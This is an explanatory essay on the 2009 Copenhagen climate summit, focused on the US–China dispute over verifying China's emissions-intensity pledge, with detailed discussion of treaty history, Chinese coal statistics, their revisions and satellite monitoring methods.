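# The US–China dispute over verification at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, and what it implies for AI agreements

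## The climate treaties before 2009 and the two weeks in Copenhagen

The United Nations Climate Change Conference of December 2009 (COP15, or the Copenhagen summit) brought together delegates from 194 parties and about 115 national leaders to agree on how to deal with greenhouse gas emissions after 2012. Governments had spent two years preparing, and many people hoped for a new treaty. The summit instead produced the Copenhagen Accord, a short non-binding text that a group of leaders settled on the evening of 18 December and that the full conference did not adopt. In one of the central disputes, the United States wanted outsiders to be able to check whether China was making the emission cuts it promised, and China refused, calling such checks a breach of its sovereignty. Any agreement between the two countries to limit advanced artificial intelligence would raise a similar question about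 who checks whom, and how.

### The 1992 treaty, Kyoto and the Senate

The talks take place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty adopted in May 1992 and in force since March 1994. The initials also refer to the treaty's secretariat. The treaty aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Its members meet every year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. *Status of the Copenhagen Climate Change Negotiations* (2009), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, noted that few of the treaty's many commitments had numbers attached and that countries faced no sanction for missing them.

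The treaty divides countries into lists. According to the UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, Annex I covers the industrialised countries that belonged to the OECD in 1992, together with Russia, the Baltic states and several other formerly communist countries of Europe. The rest are "non-Annex I" parties, in practice developing countries, and include China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. In the preamble, according to the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, governments noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions and that emissions per person in developing countries were still fairly low. From this they drew the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the problem but the rich ones should move first. Countries can change lists but seldom do. Malta asked to join Annex I after entering the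 European Union, and the Copenhagen conference agreed.

In December 1997, at Kyoto in Japan, the parties added a protocol that set numerical targets for developed countries. Annex I countries agreed to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, with a separate target for each country. Developing countries took on no targets.

The US Senate had objected to that arrangement before the Kyoto meeting began. On 25 July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997) to pass *S. Res. 98* (U.S. Senate, 1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution after its sponsors, Senators Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. The senators resolved that the United States should not sign any climate agreement, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that set new emission limits for Annex I countries without also setting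 "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, summarises the Senate's objection as one to a deal that legally bound developed countries but not developing countries over the same years.

Such a resolution has no legal force, but the Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, and 95 senators had just said what they would not accept. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not join. According to the Congressional Research Service, his reasons included the lack of commitments from developing countries. The Protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States.

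In 1997 the senators had expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the United States and the other OECD members as early as 2015, but this had already happened by the time of Copenhagen. Annex I countries still accounted for most of the extra greenhouse gas that had built up in the atmosphere since the Industrial Revolution, so each camp could cite a true figure to support its position.

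### The Bali deadline

Kyoto's targets ran only to the end of 2012. In December 2007, in Bali, Indonesia, the parties agreed to negotiate what would follow and to finish in Copenhagen two years later. The negotiation had two tracks. A working group under the Kyoto Protocol, which had existed since 2005, was to settle further targets for the developed countries that had joined Kyoto. A new working group under the 1992 treaty included all the treaty's parties, among them the United States, and dealt with emission cuts, adaptation to a warmer climate, finance and technology. Its mandate was the Bali Action Plan.

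In that plan, developing countries agreed for the first time to negotiate over their own "nationally appropriate mitigation actions", steps to limit emissions that each country would choose to suit its circumstances. Rich countries were to support these actions with technology, money and training. The sentence in the UNFCCC's text that sets this out ends with the words "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". Negotiators soon shortened the phrase to MRV, for measurement, reporting and verification. This means measuring the emissions or the action, publishing the result and having it checked.

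Negotiators bargained over where to put the words "measurable, reportable and verifiable". The Congressional Research Service found that in a draft circulated early on 15 December 2007, the words began the sentence and plainly described what developing countries would do. In the final version they come at the end, after the clause about technology and finance, and can be read as covering the developing countries' actions, the rich countries' support, or both. The sentence also leaves open who does the verifying. By late 2009 most governments accepted that MRV should apply to both the support and the actions, but they still disagreed on how much of the developing countries' effort it covered and whether foreigners should have any part in it.

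Developed countries wanted to merge the two tracks into a single agreement with commitments for all countries. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of about 130 developing countries, wanted to keep Kyoto as a separate instrument with binding targets for rich countries. Some delegations walked out of a session in Bangkok in October 2009 over a proposal to join the two. By then, the negotiating text for the wider track had at one point reached nearly 200 pages, with thousands of square brackets marking disputed wording.

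### What the conference could produce

The conference works by consensus because its parties have never agreed on draft rule 42 of their rules of procedure, which covers voting. At each session they apply the other draft rules and leave that one out, so a decision passes only if no party formally objects. On the opening day at Copenhagen, Papua New Guinea proposed that a two-thirds majority should be enough. According to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its fifteenth session* (2010), the president of the conference consulted the parties, found no consensus for the change, and continued without rule 42.

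The outcome could take several legal forms. A treaty, including a protocol such as Kyoto, binds the states that ratify it. For the United States, this would normally have meant going back to the Senate, although a president may also ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement. A conference decision needs no ratification. The parties adopt it by consensus in plenary and use it to direct work under the treaty, such as opening a negotiation (as the Bali Action Plan did), writing reporting guidelines or instructing a fund. As a rule, it creates no new legal duty. A political agreement is a promise among the leaders who make it. They can reach one in an evening without anyone else's approval, but it does not direct the treaty's institutions unless the conference adopts it.

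Australia, Costa Rica, Japan, Tuvalu and the United States had submitted drafts of a new protocol six months before the summit, as the treaty requires. China, India and Saudi Arabia were among those that opposed a new protocol. By the opening day, several leaders were predicting a political agreement, with a treaty to follow.

### The pledges

Most of the large economies arrived with a number. The main ones, as the Congressional Research Service compiled them, were these:

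| Party | Pledge for 2020 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 17% below 2005 | Provisional, to be matched to whatever Congress passed |
| European Union | 20% below 1990, or 30% | 20% already in EU law; 30% if others made comparable commitments |
| Japan | 25% below 1990 | Conditional on action by all countries |
| China | Emissions intensity 40–45% below 2005 | Voluntary and domestic |
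| India | Emissions intensity 20–25% below 2005 | Voluntary and domestic |
| Brazil | 36–39% below projected 2020 emissions | Voluntary |

The American figure is smaller when measured against the older baseline, at roughly 4% below 1990 levels. It also depended on legislation that Congress had not yet passed. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill in June 2009, but the Senate was still working on its own.

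China's pledge was of a different type. Emissions intensity is the carbon dioxide a country emits per unit of economic output, so total emissions in 2020 would depend on how fast the economy grew:

emissions in 2020 ÷ emissions in 2005 = (1 − cut in intensity) × (output in 2020 ÷ output in 2005)

With a cut of 40–45%, emissions would stay at their 2005 level only if the economy grew by about 3.5 to 4% a year. At 8% a year, output would more than triple over the fifteen years, and emissions would rise by about 75 to 90% even if China fully kept its pledge. The Congressional Research Service thought the goal could hold emissions at about their 2009 level, which seems to assume a sharp slowdown in growth. Even so, China had never offered a quantified goal before. But it did not offer this one as an international commitment, and it resisted independent review of its progress.

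### 7 to 19 December

The conference opened on 7 December at the Bella Center, which had room for 15,000 people, though more than 40,000 had applied to attend. The delegates elected Connie Hedegaard, a Danish minister, as president. During the first week, *The Guardian* published a leaked draft agreement that negotiators believed the Danish hosts had written. On 9 December, Tuvalu asked for the plenary to be suspended until the proposals for a new protocol had been dealt with. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that sits in on UN environmental talks, published the fullest public account of what followed in its *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

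On Monday 14 December the African countries and the least developed countries, backed by the rest of the Group of 77, called for a halt to almost all negotiations except those on new Kyoto targets, in protest that ministers' informal talks had covered only the other negotiating track. The Kyoto working group held its closing meeting late on the evening of 15 December and the wider working group held its own early the next morning, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 15 December 2009* (2009). Neither group had finished its work. The wider group forwarded an incomplete draft core decision and nine incomplete accompanying drafts.

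The leaders' part of the conference began on Wednesday 16 December. Hedegaard stepped down so that the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, could preside, and she announced that Denmark would introduce two texts. Brazil, China, India and Sudan objected at once. The Chinese delegate told the presidency that it could not "put forward text from the sky". Consultations on how to proceed took up the rest of the day, and a plenary scheduled for 1 p.m. did not meet until 10 p.m.

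Around noon on Thursday 17 December, Rasmussen gave way and agreed to work from the parties' own drafts. Nine drafting groups started on the wider track and five on Kyoto. Late that evening, the chair of the group on emission cuts reported that positions on many paragraphs were fixed. When the groups took stock at three in the morning, most had made little progress.

The talks on money moved faster. The United States had not named a sum for developing countries when the conference opened. On the 17th Hillary Clinton, the Secretary of State, announced in Copenhagen that the United States would help raise $100 billion a year by 2020, provided that all the major economies committed to cuts and were open about carrying them out.

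On the morning of Friday 18 December, Rasmussen convened an informal session at which a limited number of leaders spoke. Wen Jiabao, the Chinese premier, was the first national leader to speak, followed by President Lula of Brazil and then Barack Obama. For the rest of the day, presidents and prime ministers negotiated in small rooms while many of the regular negotiators waited in the corridors. Accounts of who wrote the Accord differ. The American delegate later said about 30 countries were involved and the Venezuelan delegate said 25, whereas World Nuclear News, in *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009), credited a small group that included the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa but no European leader. These accounts are compatible, because the larger group worked on the whole text and the five countries settled the last disputed points, including the clause on verification,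 that evening.

Obama announced the deal and flew home. Many delegates first heard of it on the internet. In the Accord, the leaders recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited countries to submit pledges by 31 January 2010. They also promised developing countries $30 billion over 2010–2012 and adopted the $100 billion goal for 2020. C2ES reported in *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties* that all the major economies, including China for the first time, had made explicit pledges, but it saw no clear path to a binding treaty.

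The closing plenary met at three in the morning on Saturday 19 December. Rasmussen presented the Accord, asked the conference to adopt it and gave delegates an hour to read it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected to the text, to how the leaders had produced it, or to both. The European Union, the African Union and the spokespeople for the small island states and the least developed countries wanted to adopt the Accord, as did most other delegations that spoke. At 8:03 Rasmussen suspended the session because there was no consensus, and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, joined the talks on the floor.

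At 10:35 Philip Weech of the Bahamas, who was chairing, read out a decision that the conference "takes note" of the Accord, and nobody blocked it. The Accord would be recorded as an attachment, with a list of the countries that supported it. A country would be listed only after confirming in writing that it wanted to be. South Africa then pointed out that the delegates had taken the decision while formally sitting as the Kyoto Protocol's meeting, and the secretariat had to correct the record. The conference gave both working groups another year, until the next session in Mexico, and closed at 2:14 p.m.

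## What it takes to verify a country's emissions

A government can do the measuring and reporting in MRV by itself, but verification needs somebody else. The US National Research Council's *Verifying Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010) defined verification as an independent look at monitoring data to help decide whether a country's real emissions match its treaty obligations. According to The Nation's *Climate Clash in Cancún*, by December 2010 the United States and China had agreed on how to measure and report but still disagreed about who had the authority to verify.

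The Council's definition does not fit China's pledge for 2020 well, because the definition assumes a treaty obligation and China had offered a voluntary, domestic goal. Outsiders could still ask whether China was doing what it had announced, but China could reply that it had no obligation to prove it.

A state is transparent if it discloses what it is doing, whether or not anyone checks. China was fairly transparent about energy. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) used energy balances that the National Bureau of Statistics publishes every year, one for the whole country and one for each of 30 provinces. Any competent researcher can calculate emissions from them. But China did not publish yearly emission totals, and the climate treaty gave outsiders no right to see the company returns behind the balances. Verification is also possible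 with little transparency, if inspectors see everything and report in confidence.

### How a country counts its emissions

Governments estimate their emissions from records of what people burn, make and grow, rather than measuring them directly. They use methods set by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. For each activity, they multiply a quantity, such as tonnes of cement, by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit. They then add up the results for energy, industrial processes, land use (including farming and forestry) and waste. Energy and land use account for well over 90% of the world's emissions, so a checker can concentrate on those.

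For fuel, the calculation is:

CO₂ = fuel burned × energy per tonne × carbon per unit of energy × share of the carbon that burns × 44/12

The last term converts the weight of carbon into the weight of carbon dioxide. Oil and gas vary little in quality, but coal varies a good deal. In 2015 Liu, Guan and colleagues, in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, reported measurements of 602 coal samples from China's 100 largest mining areas, together with data from 4,243 state-owned mines. Chinese coal turned out to contain a lot of ash, about 27% on average against 14% for American coal, and so gives less heat per tonne. Their averages and the IPCC's default values compare as follows:

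| | Measured Chinese coal | IPCC default |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per tonne | 20.6 gigajoules | 28.2 gigajoules |
| Carbon per gigajoule | 26.3 kg | 25.8 kg |
| Share of carbon that burns | 92% | 98% |
| CO₂ per tonne of coal (calculated from the rows above) | 1.83 tonnes | 2.61 tonnes |

Two honest compilers with the same coal tonnage could therefore differ by 30% in their emissions estimates. Nearly all of that difference comes from the figures they use for the energy in a tonne of coal. If they started with the coal's total energy content instead, as many compilers do, their estimates could differ by only about 4%.

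The IPCC's guidelines allow for this by offering three tiers of methods. A Tier 1 estimate uses a default factor for each fuel, Tier 2 uses factors specific to the country, and Tier 3 also distinguishes between technologies and operating conditions. China used Tier 2 for its first two official inventories, according to Zhu (2015), and cross-checked the result with a simpler method.

Cement has to be counted separately from fuel because heating limestone to make clinker, cement's main ingredient, releases carbon dioxide from the rock itself. Compilers often estimate clinker output from cement output with a standard ratio. Liu and colleagues used China's actual clinker figures instead and got emissions 32–45% below earlier estimates. Land use is even harder to measure, because the net carbon dioxide from farms and forests can be uncertain by more than 100% even with the official methods, so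 compilers cannot be sure whether the land is releasing the gas or absorbing it. By contrast, the National Research Council found that many developed countries reported an uncertainty of less than 5% for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. China's pledge concerned carbon dioxide per unit of economic output, so a checker would have worked mostly on fuel and cement, where the methods are most reliable.

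### What checking meant in 2009

The mildest form of checking is a review of the country's own report. Reviewers look at whether the country used an approved method, whether its totals add up and whether this year's numbers are consistent with last year's. They can also question the officials who compiled the figures, in writing or in person. At a statistics office, reviewers can trace a national total back to the returns behind it, but they do not see the mines and power stations the returns came from. None of these checks will expose a government that enters a false coal figure and keeps all its other figures consistent with it. Detecting that requires an estimate that does not depend on the government's own data.

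The treaty's rules were quite different for the two groups of countries, as the National Research Council described them shortly after Copenhagen:

| | Annex I countries | Developing countries, including China |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | No set frequency; often dependent on foreign funding |
| Gases | Six | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide |
| Detail | Categories within each sector, such as aluminium production | Sector totals only |
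| Earlier years | Every year back to 1990 | Not required |
| Methods and data sources | Full documentation | Not required |
| Outside review | Teams of inventory experts | None |

The expert teams compared an Annex I country's emissions per unit of activity with those of other countries and looked into anything unusual. Where possible, they also compared its energy statistics with those of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data. They did not rebuild the inventory or test it against independent measurements. So if China had accepted every rule that bound the United States in 2009, it would have had to answer questions about its reports, but not let foreigners inspect its power stations.

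China had filed only one national communication before the summit, in 2004, and its inventory covered 1994. Beijing Review's *Current GHG Emissions in China* (2008) gave the official total for that year as 4.06 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (all gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). It also gave a tentative estimate by Chinese experts of 6.1 billion tonnes for 2004, about 50% more. When delegates met in Copenhagen, the data in China's only official inventory were therefore fifteen years old, and China had no official inventory for 2005, the base year of its own pledge. It reported one in its second communication, in 2012.

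Cost does not explain the gap. The National Research Council estimated that about $11 million over five years would significantly improve the emissions inventories of ten of the largest emitters among developing countries, including China and India. The Congressional Research Service noted on the eve of the summit that China had resisted rules that would require it to report regularly.

### The arithmetic of China's target

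If China's economy grew 8% a year, its output in 2020 would be 3.17 times the 2005 level, and China could cut its emissions intensity by the promised 45% while still emitting about 75% more. At 5% growth, output would roughly double, and the same cut in intensity would leave emissions only 14% higher. Someone who knew only that Chinese emissions had risen by 75% therefore could not tell whether China had met its target. That rise would be consistent with the target at 8% growth, but at 5% growth it would mean that intensity had fallen by only 16%.

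The checker therefore needs four numbers: emissions and output in 2005, and both again in 2020. Suppose that each reported figure equals the true one multiplied by an error factor, so that a factor of 0.9 means an understatement of 10%. Then:

reported intensity ratio = true intensity ratio × (emissions error in 2020 ÷ emissions error in 2005) ÷ (output error in 2020 ÷ output error in 2005)

The intensity ratio is intensity in 2020 divided by intensity in 2005, which is 0.55 for a cut of 45%. If China reports a cut of 45%, the truth depends on the errors as follows:

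| Error in the reported figures | True cut in intensity |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 2020 emissions understated by 10% | 38.9% |
| Emissions understated by 10% in both years | 45% |
| Growth reported as 8% a year, really 7% | 36.8% |
| 2020 emissions understated by 10% and growth reported as 8%, really 7% | 29.7% |

A statistics office that misses the same share of emissions every year, for example by leaving out some small coal mines, will still get the percentage cut right, because the error appears in both years and cancels. An error that changes between the two years distorts the result, and can make an honest government's cut look smaller than it was. If an office misses a tenth of emissions in 2005 and later learns to count them all, a true cut of 45% will look like 38.9% unless the office also corrects the 2005 figure. This gives the government some reason not to improve its statistics.

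When a target is set as emissions per unit of output, output matters as much as emissions. Overstating growth by one percentage point a year inflates output by about 15% over fifteen years, which lowers the reported ratio more than hiding a tenth of the emissions would. This can happen without anyone reporting fake production, because growth is measured after inflation, and underestimating price rises overstates growth by the same amount.

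China's GDP figures gave reason for concern. Guan and colleagues found that the provinces' reported GDP for 2010 added up to about 9% more than the national figure, which they attributed to the state judging local officials largely by growth. An overstatement of that size in the 2020 figure alone would make a 40% cut in emissions per unit of GDP look like a 45% cut, moving China from the bottom of its target range to the top. The treaty's expert reviewers examined emission inventories, not national accounts, so even the full Annex I procedure would have left the GDP half of the calculation unchecked.

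### The missing coal

Most of China's carbon dioxide came from coal, which was also the weakest part of its statistics. Guan and colleagues calculated China's emissions for each year from 1997 to 2010 in two ways, from the national energy balance and from the sum of the provincial ones. The totals should have matched, but for 2010 the national data gave 7,693 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the provincial data gave 9,084 million. The difference of about 1.4 billion tonnes was roughly what Japan emitted in a year.

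The official explanation was that national and provincial statisticians used different factors to convert fuels into a common energy unit. Guan and colleagues tested this by comparing the tonnages of coal before conversion, which would have matched if conversion were the cause. The national balance recorded 3,163 million tonnes of raw coal for 2010 and the provinces 3,910 million, 24% more. For cement, pig iron and steel, however, the two sets of figures agreed to within about 3%, so the provinces were not simply exaggerating everything.

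They gave two reasons for the mismatch. The first was that small firms produced 31% of China's coal in 2009, and many kept no records. The second was political pressure, which distorted the figures in opposite directions. Local authorities that had inflated their GDP tended to report enough energy use to match it, while the national goal of using energy 20% more efficiently by 2010 encouraged under-reporting of coal. If this explanation was right, the true figure lay between the two totals, but no one could determine it from the published data.

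The gap mattered for an intensity target because it grew from 5% in 2004 to 18% in 2010. If the national figures had shown intensity falling by 20% over those six years, the provincial emissions figures, divided by the same GDP, would have shown a fall of only about 10%.

Most of the answer came from the Chinese state itself. In ordinary years its statisticians collect returns from large businesses and only sample the small ones. For 2013 they held an economic census meant to cover every firm in industry and services, and they used it to revise past figures. The first signs of the revision appeared in a statistical abstract in 2015. *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), from the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA, reported that coal use for 2000–2013, measured by energy content, was now up to 14% higher than before. In tonnes,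 the figure for 2012 rose almost 17%, from 3.53 billion to 4.12 billion, as Rappler reported. The increase alone exceeded 70% of the coal the United States burned in a year, and the statistics bureau had published it "without fanfare", as Fortune (2015) noted, quoting the *New York Times*. According to Mathews and Tan's *The Revision of China's Energy and Coal Consumption Data* (2015), that newspaper put the story on its front page on 3 November, a few weeks before governments met in Paris to agree on a new climate deal.

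The bureau gave no specific explanation. Analysts at the research firm BNEF, cited by the American environmental group NRDC, traced most of the extra coal to small illegal mines that the government had tried to close. Factories rather than power stations had burned most of it. This fits what Guan and colleagues had suspected three years earlier. The national tonnage for 2012 also moved about 70% of the way towards the provincial total, which suggests that the national figure had been the less accurate of the two.

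Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculated in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that the revision added 925 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 11%, to China's emissions for 2013, and 7.6 billion tonnes to the total for 2000–2013. A revision that large might have put a country with a fixed emissions cap in breach. It made very little difference to an intensity target, because the bureau had raised its estimates of coal use by 12–14% for every year from 2005 onwards. Even if the base year got the smallest of those corrections and the final year the largest, a reported cut of 45% would become 44%.

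That reassurance holds only if the corrected figure for 2005 is right. Korsbakken and colleagues point out that the census gathered no data on earlier years, and that the bureau revised the figures for more distant years by extrapolation. The errors cancel so closely partly because statisticians in 2015 assumed that a similar share of coal had gone uncounted a decade earlier.

The revision did make other parts of the record more consistent. In the unrevised data for 2012, China's coal production plus net imports, adjusted for changes in stocks, exceeded reported consumption by 274 million tonnes. For 2013 the discrepancy fell to 0.1%, and the gap between provincial and national figures almost vanished. Outsiders could see from published tables that something was wrong, and roughly where, but they could not have settled the matter without the census, which only the Chinese government could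 carry out.

The main international inventories helped less than one would expect from their number, because many of them start from the same Chinese statistics. After the revision, the National Bureau of Statistics sent the IEA new energy balances for 2011 to 2013, and the IEA changed its own data to match, as it explained in *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*.

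Liu and colleagues used a different method and got a lower figure. They distrusted reported consumption, so they calculated coal use from production, trade and stocks. This gave them energy use about 10% above the national statistics for 2000–2012. They then applied their measured emission factors, which lowered the result by more than the extra coal had raised it. For 2013 they estimated emissions from fuel and cement at 2.49 billion tonnes of carbon, about 9.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with an uncertainty of 7.3%. The estimate in EDGAR, a widely used global inventory, was 2.84 billion tonnes of carbon. Liu and colleagues give the difference as 14%, which is a share of their own figure; as a share of EDGAR's it is 12%.

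Korsbakken and colleagues note that other researchers disputed the estimate, particularly the carbon content it assigned to a tonne of coal, and that it was made too early to use the revised statistics. They accepted its figure for carbon content per unit of energy, which varies less. So in 2015 specialists had two corrections of more than 10% each, in opposite directions. No estimate of China's emissions for a given year would have been generally accepted as accurate to within 5%. A lower emission factor hardly affects the intensity calculation if it applies equally to 2005 and 2020, but it would if coal quality had changed between those years.

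Official figures proved more reliable for the growth of coal use than for its level. Korsbakken and colleagues compared successive versions of the same figures and found that revisions had raised the yearly growth rate by 0.38 percentage points on average since 2001. The level for most years had risen by 5–10% after one census and 10–15% after the next. Even so, an error of 0.38 points a year in the same direction for fifteen years would add up to about 6%, enough to turn a reported intensity cut of 45% into one of about 42%.

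The revision may or may not be a reason to trust Chinese figures more. NRDC's *Paris Climate Agreement Explained* presented it as a sign that China was working to make its statistics accurate, and pointed to new rules requiring companies in 24 industries to report their emissions. China also planned to have outside firms verify company reports for a national carbon market. A government trying to deceive other countries would be unlikely to publish such awkward numbers just before a summit. But the corrections have nearly always been upwards, which suggests a lasting tendency to undercount. The outside firms would also be checking companies on behalf of the Chinese state, so other countries would still have to trust its totals.

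### Measuring the gas itself

In principle, a checker can ignore the statistics and measure the air. If a country emits carbon dioxide, the concentration will be higher downwind of it than upwind. Scientists combine such readings with a model of the winds to estimate the emissions that would produce them, a method known as tracer-transport inversion. The method gave the net global flow of carbon dioxide into the atmosphere to within 10%, according to the National Research Council. For a single country's human emissions, the uncertainty in 2010 could exceed 100%.

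Plants, soils and oceans cause most of the trouble. They absorb and release far more carbon dioxide than people emit, and the amounts fluctuate. The roughly 150 stations of the international monitoring network made matters worse for this purpose, since scientists had deliberately placed them far from cities and power plants in order to study the natural cycle. The Council's committee summarised the position like this:

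| Quantity | Method | Uncertainty in 2010 | Expected in 3–5 years with investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National CO₂ from fossil fuels | Inventories of developed countries | Up to 25% | Under 10% |
| National CO₂ from fossil fuels | Measurements of the atmosphere | 50% to over 100% | From under 10% to 50% |
| CO₂ from a city or power plant | Measurements of the atmosphere | Over 100% | 10–25% |
| CO₂ from deforestation | Satellite images of land | 25–100% | 10–25% |
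| National methane, all human sources | Measurements of the atmosphere | 25% to over 100% | 10–50% |

Verifying China's target required much more precise estimates than this. For a given GDP, emissions in 2020 would be only 9% higher after a 40% cut in intensity than after a 45% cut. With no cut in intensity, they would be 82% higher than after a 45% cut. An atmospheric estimate that was uncertain by 100% could not have distinguished a 45% cut from no cut.

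There was also no suitable satellite when the leaders met, though Barack Obama said at Copenhagen that satellite imagery could do much of the monitoring. NASA had built the Orbiting Carbon Observatory to measure carbon dioxide, but its launch failed in February 2009. It would have measured concentrations to within 1–2 parts per million in patches of about 1.3 by 2.3 km, which is fine enough to detect the dome of polluted air over a city or large power plant, where the concentration is 1–10 parts per million above its surroundings. But it would have passed over the same ground only once every 16 days and sampled 7–12% of the land surface, and its planned life was two years.

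The committee wanted NASA to build a replacement, at about $278 million, and to add ground stations near large sources. It also recommended measuring radiocarbon, at $5–10 million a year. Living things contain this radioactive form of carbon, but in coal and oil it decayed long ago, so a shortage of it in the air indicates carbon dioxide from fossil fuel. The committee thought that, with these additions, independent checks on large countries' fossil-fuel emissions could be accurate to within 10% in about five years, though its table allowed for an uncertainty of up to 50% in some countries. It expected greater accuracy for changes over a decade, because a steady error in the method largely cancels out, as it does in the intensity calculation.

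NASA launched the replacement, OCO-2, in July 2014. It keeps the 16-day cycle and observes a strip about 10 km wide, so most of the country is outside its view at any one time. It can test a power plant's reported emissions when it passes over the plant in clear weather. Japan's GOSAT-GW, in orbit since June 2025, can scan a much wider strip or look more closely at a chosen area, such as a large city. The European Union has commissioned a group of satellites, CO2M, specifically to help check national emissions.

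Satellites can also track the activity that produces carbon dioxide, rather than the carbon dioxide itself. Nitrogen oxides come out of the same chimneys but last only hours or days in the air, so they are easy to see over their sources. Liu and colleagues found that the satellite record of these gases over China agreed with their estimate that energy use grew by 9.9% a year from 2000 to 2010, rather than the 8.8% in the national statistics. The ratio of nitrogen oxides to carbon dioxide changes as plants install cleaner equipment, so the record is better evidence of a trend than of total emissions. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and technology companies, uses satellite images of the vapour plumes from individual power plants to estimate how hard each plant is running. To convert that into tonnes of carbon dioxide, it still needs to know what kind of coal the plant burns.

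## The American demand and the Chinese objection

No satellite could have checked China's target in 2009, so outside verification required China's consent. In the summit's second week, the *New York Times* article *China and U.S. Hit Strident Impasse at Climate Talks* (Broder and Kanter, 2009) reported that China was refusing any international monitoring and that the United States would not back a deal without stringent verification. Neither government had made clear in public what the verifiers would do.

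### What the United States asked for

American speakers were clearest about what they did not want. Senator John Kerry, a leading supporter of climate legislation, told reporters in Copenhagen that the United States would not send inspectors to China. He wanted the two countries to exchange information and share methods. David Doniger of the environmental group NRDC also ruled out factory visits. Both remarks appear in Dialogue Earth's *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV*, whose reporter could find no clear definition of the proposed oversight from either side.

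Hillary Clinton also left open what standard China would have to meet. When a journalist asked about this at her press conference on 17 December, she replied that there were many credible ways to achieve transparency and that the negotiators should choose among them (Clinton 2009, *Remarks at the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). She said that only a refusal to pursue transparency at all would be "kind of a dealbreaker".

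Other Americans described a much stronger demand. Chandler and Smith (2009), in *President Obama's Chances of Success in Copenhagen*, described international inspectors who would determine whether China was meeting its targets. John Lee, in *How China Stiffed the World in Copenhagen*, imagined teams of foreign economists, scientists and inspectors roaming the country. A Chinese official following the American debate could have expected anything from an exchange of data to foreign inspectors at factories.

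The vagueness also blurred the difference between transparency and verification. A month earlier, Barack Obama and the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, had issued a joint statement in Beijing. According to Beijing Review (2009), it called for "full transparency" about how emission cuts were carried out and what support rich countries provided. Clinton cited the statement as proof that China had already agreed and was now "backing away". Her charge holds only if transparency included review by outsiders. If it meant only disclosure, China could refuse international verification in December without going back on the November statement.

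### The case for checking and the Chinese replies

In *The Copenhagen Incarnation of Trust but Verify*, written at the conference for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Nathan Hultman explained why verification mattered so much. Unlike Kyoto, the new approach let each country set its own target and carry it out through its own laws, and it dropped penalties for failure. A country that cuts emissions bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone, so a government that suspects others of holding back has a reason to hold back too. Without penalties, a government's main outside incentive to keep its promise is that others can see whether it does. Hultman compared this with Cold War arms control and its maxim "trust but verify", though he noted that two countries counting warheads had an easier task than 192 countries reducing emissions.

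China replied that its target was unconditional. Wen Jiabao told the conference that China had not linked it to any other country's target. If that was true, China would not reduce its efforts because others did, and it needed no reassurance about them. But this answers only half of the argument, because other governments' willingness to cut emissions could still depend on seeing China's cuts, whatever China's reasons for making them.

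Wen also pointed out that emissions had risen in many developed countries despite their Kyoto targets, which is a stronger objection to the American case. Yearly expert reviews let everyone see the increases, but they happened anyway. Making failure visible changes a government's behavior only if someone, at home or abroad, penalizes it for failing.

The United States also argued that the largest emitter's figures were too important to take on trust. According to Dialogue Earth's *When elephants fight*, Kerry warned that China's emissions would be 40% larger than America's by 2020. A 10% error in China's total would have exceeded the entire emissions of most countries, and the mismatches in its coal statistics showed that errors of that size were possible.

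China replied that its government would answer for the target at home. Wen promised to write it into the national development plan as a mandatory goal, subject to supervision "by law and public opinion". He also promised to improve statistics and publish more results. Chandler and Smith report that China also argued that the United States relied on self-reporting under its own Clean Air Act, so a country that had responsibly volunteered a target should get the same trust. They add that America had a thirty-year record of reliable reporting and China did not. The comparison is also weak because American companies report under the Act to a regulator that can take them to court, while China's central government would have been reporting on itself, in a country where the ruling party controls the courts and much of the press. Domestic supervision could catch a provincial official who falsified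 returns, but it offered little protection if the central government decided to misstate the national total.

American negotiators also had to consider Congress. According to Doniger, Congress had long wanted China to provide a firm number for its emissions and accept international oversight of its actions. China supplied a number in November, leaving oversight in dispute. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who favoured mandatory American cuts, said the United States felt "burned" by trading partners that had not complied with free trade agreements. He expected opponents of the climate bill to argue that, without outside checks on China, jobs would move there. Lee and Johnston (2010), in *The Copenhagen Challenge*, quoted Whitehouse and noted that a treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate and even the domestic bill needed 60.

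Kerry added a threat that countries that stayed outside an agreement could not expect to "dump high carbon goods" on American markets. Doniger argued that the same trade provisions gave China a reason to disclose more, because the American bills exempted countries that were doing all they could about warming, and disclosure would make it easier for China to show that it was.

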